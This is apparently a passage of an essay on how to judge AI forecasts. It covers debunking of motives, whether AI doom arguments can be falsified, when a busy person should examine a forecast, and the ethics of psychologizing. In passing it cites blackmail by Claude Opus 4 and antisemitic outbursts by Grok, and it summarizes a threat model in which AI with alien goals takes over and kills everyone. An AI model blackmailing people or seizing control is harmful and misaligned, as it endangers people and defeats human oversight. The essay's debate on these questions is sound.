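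The critic can get evidence from what the executive says only if he commits himself to some statements being less likely than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he expects a salesman to promise miracles 70 per cent of the time, warn of disaster 25 per cent and report a stall 5 per cent. He expects someone who simply reports what he has seen to do these things 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. A promise of miracles is then 1.75 times as likely from the salesman as from the other speaker, a warning is slightly less likely, and a report of a stall is only a sixth as likely. The critic can't make every statement more likely from a salesman, because the percentages for each speaker have to add up to 100.

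An explanation that fits every statement might still be correct, since a skilled salesman may have an answer for every occasion. But the critic then needs evidence beyond the statements themselves, such as private emails like the Merrill Lynch analyst's.

### Three versions of one charge

The charge that people who predict revolutions are chronically biased can avoid these problems or run into all of them, depending on how broadly the critic states it.

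A dismissal undermines itself when it claims that nobody can think clearly about technology. That claim also applies to the critic's belief that AI will stall and to his reading of the history he offers as proof, so he can't accept the claim and still use that history as evidence for it.

A narrower version is that people who predict technological revolutions expect too much. A critic who predicts no revolution can claim this without undermining himself, though the claim would apply to a critic who predicts that AI companies will collapse and drag down the world economy. The claim fails if he protects it from counterexamples, for instance by saying that everyone whose bold prediction came true was a sober engineer and not a prophet, because then no outcome could show that he is wrong. Even if he avoids this, he needs a fair sample of predictions, not just the failures he remembers.

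The narrowest version criticizes particular forecasters for a measured error. For example, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. A critic can show this by comparing its predictions with published results, and nothing in the criticism casts doubt on that method. A critic who expects the same forecasters to repeat the error next year is also making a forecast, but the criticism doesn't rule out forecasts based on a measured record. This version therefore doesn't undermine itself. It justifies moving the scenario's dates later, not ignoring them. It can also soon go out of date, because the same forecasters were later too cautious.

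*Defending Moral Judgment* describes a similar trade-off for sweeping debunking arguments in ethics, which can identify an influence on belief that is "either substantial or defective, but not both". Nearly all forecasters extend trends, so this habit explains a great many forecasts, but it is often sound. Sponsorship distorts drug trials, but its average effect is modest. The trade-off is weaker for narrow charges. When companies compared their own antipsychotics with rivals' drugs, for example, the influence of sponsorship seems to have been both substantial and defective.

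### Are stories of doom unfalsifiable?

Forecasters can also hold a theory that fits whatever happens. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that today's training methods will produce AI with goals very unlike ours, and that once such AI is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett and his co-authors founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but readers can judge their argument without trusting them.

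Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. But they count misbehaviour as support for their theory, including a case of blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues object that we could explain away anyone's kindness this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, and they don't require proof from a superintelligence that already exists.

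The cookie comparison is unfair in one respect. We trust the colleague partly because of long experience that office workers hardly ever poison each other, and we have no such experience of superintelligent AI. The cookies would also be much weaker evidence of generosity if the office had sacked everyone who didn't bring them.

If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory, they must count good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose a test would reveal serious misbehaviour with probability 0.02 if an AI had alien goals and 0.001 if it didn't. Misbehaviour would then multiply the odds of alien goals by 20, and good behaviour would multiply them by about 0.98. One good result would hardly matter, but a hundred in independent tests would cut the odds to about 15 per cent of what they were. The tests would have to be independent, though, and a million friendly conversations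 of the same kind may show little about what an AI would do if it had the power to take over.

Barnett and colleagues risk the same mistake. They say the recorded misbehaviour is evidence of "human drives" rather than alien ones, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But people have done almost everything a chatbot can do in words, so it is hard to see what would count as alien. One candidate is the strange behaviour models show when given bizarre inputs designed to break their training. Barnett and colleagues set this aside because they see no reason to expect that a superintelligent AI would face such inputs.

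A related complaint, made in *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, is that the case for doom lists separate dangers, so when someone rules out one route to extinction, another appears. Listing several dangers does not by itself make the case unfalsifiable. If there are five independent dangers with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is 41 per cent, and ruling one out lowers it to 34 per cent. The complaint is justified if the forecaster adds a new danger whenever one is ruled out, to keep the total at 41 per cent.

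The best reply to the charge is that we can only test a theory against a rival. Events have favoured people who expected AI to become powerful and act on its own over people who thought machines would stay simple tools. But someone who expects equally powerful AI to remain safe will predict much the same as Yudkowsky and Soares until AI is strong enough to take over. If their theory is untestable for now for that reason, so is the prediction that AI will remain safe. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts much of the charge but adds that sceptics also give conflicting reasons why AI will be safe, and that much of the dispute depends on people's starting assumptions.

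This reply defends taking the danger seriously better than it defends being nearly certain of it. If two theories have predicted the same observations so far, those observations can't have moved anyone from an even chance to 95 per cent. The confidence has to come from theoretical arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can shape only genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so it gives much closer control. A reader of their essay replied that developers adjust those connections with a simple rule and choose the rule's targets largely by trial and error, so their control is not very fine. Because this dispute is about how training works, people can make progress on it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

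The two sides could also test part of their disagreement on the next models. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by finding and fixing faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If each new generation became harder to control despite the fixes, that would count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes which work on weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to defeat humanity, and that people will get only one try. They could say now which fixes they expect to stop working as models improve, and at about what level of ability. *AI 2027* could likewise be proved wrong because it gives predictions month by month, so the scenario is falsifiable, whatever its faults.

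## May one dismiss a forecast without examining it?

Checking a forecast takes time, even one as detailed as *AI 2027*. A bookkeeper with a full-time job and two small children might hear on the radio that AI will do most research within three years. She knows little about AI and could spend weeks on the arguments without finishing them, so she is tempted to forget about the forecast.

### The case for not listening

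Most alarming claims are false, and there are too many for one person to check. Someone who heard one a week and spent 20 hours checking each would spend as much time on them as on a part-time job.

She may also be unable to judge the arguments. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes this problem in the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and after them the replies to the rebuttals. Later he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and ignores arguments against it,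 however good they sound.

Alexander thinks most people should do this most of the time, because anyone who believed every argument they couldn't answer would be easy to swindle. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies and, almost immediately afterwards, that 50 to 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong. If that many are wrong, doctors are right to wait before acting on new ones.

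He admits that this policy has a drawback, since only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is false. What sounds strange also depends on the people one knows. The San Francisco researcher's friends find it strange to doubt the same forecast that sounds strange to the bookkeeper.

### Krueger's eight rules

In 2023 a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, and the press secretary laughed. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, tells this story and answers that the worry is not crazy. But David Krueger, who is an AI researcher, had earlier defended colleagues who gave the idea no time. In 2019 Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, set out eight sensible rules of thumb that count against the idea of an AI takeover ("x-risk" is short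 for existential risk). He worded them as someone who had seen only a few headlines might, and he knew that some rested on mistakes. They have aged differently:

| Reason to ignore the danger | Does it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders worry about it | No, and it was already false in 2019 |
| Prophets of technological doom have a poor record | Partly, but nobody has a fair count |
| Nobody can say how it would happen | Partly: detailed scenarios exist, but their later steps are speculative |
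| It comes from science fiction | No: Alan Turing also expected machines to take control |
| Nobody can test it | Partly: some forecasts now have short deadlines |
| It is too extreme | Yes, as a reason to start with a low probability |
| The AI systems I work with are stupid | No |
| It is too far off to plan for | No, if the forecast is for the next few years |

The rule about stupid systems has changed the most. In 2019 a researcher could honestly say that the systems she trained were "dumb as doorknobs", but AI has since produced hundreds of new mathematical results. However, those results don't show whether AI would try to take over.

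A reader of Krueger's list pointed out a problem with demanding a test. If someone says that putting lamb's blood on the door tonight will save your child, you have to decide whether to do it before you can see whether it works. The lack of a test is a poor reason to ignore a warning that people would have to act on before anyone could test it. Testability is still a good reason to prefer one research project to another, because researchers learn faster when they can check their results.

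Krueger thinks AI researchers should hear the case for danger if someone they respect presents it well. He is less sure they must look into it if they have seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk.

### When is it worth looking?

Decision theory gives a rule that supports Krueger's distinction. Examine a claim when

p × G > C,

where p is the chance that examining it would change your decision, G is the average gain from that change, and C is the cost of the examination. A good case from a trusted colleague has a higher p than a headline, and it often has a lower C because the colleague has already found the relevant evidence.

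Suppose the bookkeeper gives the forecast a 20 per cent chance. An evening course would cost her $1,000 and be worth $4,000 if the forecast were true and nothing if it were false. At 20 per cent, the course is worth $800 on average, so she plans to skip it. Studying the forecast for 20 hours would cost her $600 if her time is worth $30 an hour. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this would raise her estimate to 60 per cent. The course would then be worth $2,400, which is $1,400 more than its price. The expected gain from studying the forecast is therefore 0.1 × $1,400, or $140. That is less than the $600 her time is worth, so she shouldn't spend 20 hours studying the forecast.

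She might still spend an hour on a good summary by someone with no stake in AI. If reading it had a 4 per cent chance of changing her mind to the same extent, the hour would be worth $56 and cost her $30.

These calculations assume that she would change her mind for good reasons. If false arguments persuade her as easily as true ones, as Alexander found with ancient history, the forecast still has only a 20 per cent chance of being true after she has changed her mind. She would then lose $200 on average by taking the course, so studying the forecast would leave her worse off than not studying it.

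Suppose a legislator has the deciding vote on an AI safety law. A careful study of the forecast by her staff would cost $100,000 and has only a 1 per cent chance of changing her vote, but changing it would be worth $1 billion to the country. The study is therefore worth $10 million on average, a hundred times its cost, so being busy would not excuse her from ordering it.

If AI might kill everyone, the bookkeeper's life is at stake too, but her choice about the course won't affect that risk. Only the difference her decision makes matters for G, and it may be tiny even if the danger is enormous.

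### A stranger with a very large number

The rule seems to let anyone demand unlimited attention by raising the stakes. Suppose a stranger tells the bookkeeper that he can save a quadrillion lives by magic if she spends an hour learning how to help him. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that her help would save them. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, so by the rule the hour would save a thousand lives on average, and if she still refuses, he can name a larger number.

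Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging, and Krueger mentions it as one of the risks of hearing out every argument. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it, but has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives by it.

A partial answer is that the bookkeeper should find the stranger less believable as his promises grow, because someone who is making up a number can easily make up a bigger one. If he promises a thousand times as many lives and she becomes a thousand times less confident, he has gained nothing. But it is hard to show that her confidence should always fall that fast.

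She could also spend the hour testing her smoke alarms, or listening to a warning with better evidence behind it. If she ranks the claims on her attention and starts with the best, she will never spend more hours than she has. But the stranger could still rank first unless she also discounts his number.

The case for examining AI risk doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. Even the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 in 260, and no airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing. The legislator can't use Pascal's Mugging to justify ignoring the subject, though she could reasonably use it against a campaigner who answers every doubt about the evidence by claiming that even more future lives are at stake.

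### Too busy to know

If the bookkeeper doesn't examine the forecast, she has learned nothing about AI and should still give the forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true. Her lack of time is no evidence against it, because she would be just as busy if it were true.

Alexander's defence of ignoring arguments supports the same conclusion. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, he says, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, and he should keep the opinion he already had. But he also says he would refuse to "admit even the slightest possibility that you might be right". That goes too far, since keeping an estimate of 20 per cent means admitting a substantial possibility. And in many fields, true arguments are somewhat more convincing than false ones. If the bookkeeper would find 90 per cent of true forecasts convincing and 60 per cent of false ones, a convincing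 case should raise her estimate from 20 to 27 per cent.

The difference between ignoring a forecast and disbelieving it can affect what she does. If the evening course cost $500 instead of $1,000, she should take it without studying AI, because it is worth $800 to her on average. If she treated her lack of time as a reason to think the forecast false, she would turn the course down.

She could also defer to the experts, as Alexander does. He can adopt the archaeologists' view because they largely agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers don't agree about transformative AI. The median date in a 2023 survey of them, 2047, might make her doubt a three-year forecast, but it wouldn't justify dismissing transformative AI altogether.

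So if a friend asks her about the forecast, she can say that she hasn't looked into it, or that it sounds unlikely to her. She isn't entitled to call it hype, because she hasn't seen the evidence.

### Is it wrong to bring up motives?

The critic at the conference declined to listen, and he also told an audience why the executive had made his forecast. Worsnip, who holds that people should be less confident in convenient beliefs, concludes that questioning someone's motives in public debate is neither irrelevant nor a fallacy. But a relevant remark can still be wrong to make, and two philosophers have argued that remarks like the critic's often are.

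Amy Flowerree's *When to Psychologize?* (2023) is about setting aside the reasons a sincere person gives and telling them, "You really believe that because ...". In one of her cases, Sarah tells her employee Brad that his work is poor, and he decides that she is just "hormonal". In another, a woman insists on a restaurant an hour away, and her partner, who knows from long experience that she has low blood sugar, offers her a granola bar. Hormones and blood sugar can both affect mood, but Flowerree thinks the partner acts rightly because his explanation has often proved correct, whereas people have a long record of wrongly dismissing women as Brad does.

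She argues that we wrong sincere people when we mistakenly dismiss their reasons, even if only in our heads, because we deny them their place in the discussion. We should therefore dismiss someone's stated reasons only when we are in a position to know that those reasons don't motivate them. Suspicion or a statistic about similar people isn't enough. The critic can't infer from studies of drug companies that this executive's chart is not his real reason.

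A listener can still give the executive's word less weight, because she can do that without deciding what motivates him. Flowerree leaves open how much weight other people's reasons should get. But on her view, the listener would probably wrong him if she refused to look at his chart on a mere suspicion about his motives.

Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, objects that telling people about their hidden motives usually humiliates them. He thinks it can be justified, but only if the speaker is reasonably sure of the explanation, has a worthwhile aim, pursues it effectively, and will do more good than harm. Helping someone to reform is a worthwhile aim, but humiliation tends to make people defensive. Warning others is also a worthwhile aim. Smyth thinks, for example, that exposing a judge is justified if his record shows that he gives black defendants sentences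 50 per cent longer than others get for the same crimes.

The fundraiser's old scripts could be evidence of this kind, if they contained the same promise whatever the results were. The executive's critic has no comparable evidence. But he could leave out "Of course he says that" and tell the audience only that the executive is raising money. They would then have the fact they need to discount the executive's word, and the critic would not have claimed to know what the executive is thinking.

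Smyth exempts arguments that don't accuse particular people. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *The Debunking of Debunking*, on Overcoming Bias, that accusing a group humiliates many people at once, so Smyth's reasons should apply to that too. Hanson also thinks Smyth is himself debunking the debunkers by pointing to their motives. That is partly true, since Smyth warns that people enjoy humiliating their opponents, but his demand for evidence would be just as reasonable if they didn't.

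In the abstract of a talk, *In Defense of Psychologizing*, Worsnip (2026) answers the ethical objection by denying that explaining people's beliefs in this way has to be uncivil or disrespectful. Worsnip also says that it is often the only practical way to criticise those beliefs. It is hard to prove that someone has given one consideration slightly too much weight, or that their basic values are wrong. This defence is weakest for the executive's chart, which the critic can check, and stronger for his judgement about how society will look in ten years. Even then, the critic can explain why the judgement is uncertain without claiming to know why he made it.

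The speaker's position may matter too. Shields (2026), in *Psychologizing, Authority, and Propaganda*, argues that we should by default look for hidden explanations of what people in powerful formal positions say, and be more hesitant to do so with everyone else. Powerful people can do more harm by misleading us, and they can easily answer back. Treating ordinary citizens as incapable of reasoning can push them out of political life. On this view, a critic could be freer to look for hidden motives in the head of an AI company than in a junior researcher worried about extinction. But a person's power doesn't show which motive they have, so the critic still needs evidence for the motive he alleges.

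### Doomsayers and denialists

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng both speculates about motives and warns against doing so. He suggests that some people spread fear of AI to burden competitors with regulation, impress investors, get attention, pose as saviours, or sell help with complying with new laws. Others begin with mild warnings, get praise for them, and then feel bound to stay consistent. But Ng adds that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", so in policy debates he prefers to discuss the policy rather than the motives behind it.

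That is good advice, and Ng mostly follows it by criticising types of people instead of individuals. But in the letter he assumes without argument that the dangers are unrealistic, and then explains why informed people believe in them. He also doesn't discuss what might lead people to play the dangers down, although he openly says that he strongly supports open-source AI, which he thinks regulation could stifle.

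Sceptics get similar treatment when people call them "denialists". Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, did this in his essay "The rise of AI denialism". In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objects that Rosenberg confuses denialism, which is rejecting established facts despite strong evidence, with denial, which is a way of coping with something unpleasant. Stevens accepts the word "denialist" for somebody who says that AI systems never improve, but he thinks that using it for people who point out AI's flaws just prejudices readers against them.

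Stevens is right about forecasts, because there are no established facts yet about what AI will do in three years, so nobody can be in denial of them. Rosenberg could reply by attributing a motive to Stevens, who belongs to an institute that defends human exceptionalism. Neither man's affiliation would help a reader decide whether progress is slowing down.

### Which explanations do people find discrediting?

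Names like "denialist" may also persuade people more than they should. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations* (2020), Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo had participants read about Michael, who held a belief about science, religion or morality, such as that there is a God. Michael then learned something about the belief's cause, and participants rated how this should change his confidence, from −3 to 3.

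| Participants | What Michael learns | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 173 | The active brain region usually goes with true beliefs | 1.36 |
| | It goes with beliefs on that subject | 0.83 |
| | It usually goes with false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 107 | The brain region is working normally | 0.75 |
| | It is working abnormally | −0.06 |
| 258 | People tend to hold the belief if their brain, genes, thinking or childhood is normal in some way | 0.34 |
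| | They tend to hold it if one of these is abnormal | −0.17 |

(The ratings of −0.06 and −0.17 were not reliably different from zero.)

Participants sensibly gave the most weight to signs of accuracy. But they also thought Michael should become more confident when he learned only that a brain region was working normally, even though the story said that activity there had no connection with whether the belief was true. The researchers conclude that people treat normal functioning as a sign of reliability. A further experiment confirmed that people care about whether something works as it should, not how common it is. In the last experiment, people were more sceptical of explanations in terms of abnormal functioning when these were about their own beliefs than when they were about their opponents'.

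None of these experiments was about AI. If people react the same way to AI forecasts, calling forecasters a cult or sceptics "in denial" will discredit them more than the evidence justifies, because it suggests that something is wrong with their minds. People may also worry too little about normal influences, such as wanting to agree with one's friends, which could badly distort the San Francisco researcher's forecast.

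Some people don't think that bias discredits a belief. In three studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo (*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, 2021) found that people accept moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing what the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. The title of their later paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), extends this to people's own beliefs. A campaigner who feels a duty to warn about AI, or a critic who feels a duty to resist the companies, might therefore admit to being biased and see nothing to correct. Anyone who wants to change their minds will need to present evidence about AI in addition to showing that they are biased.
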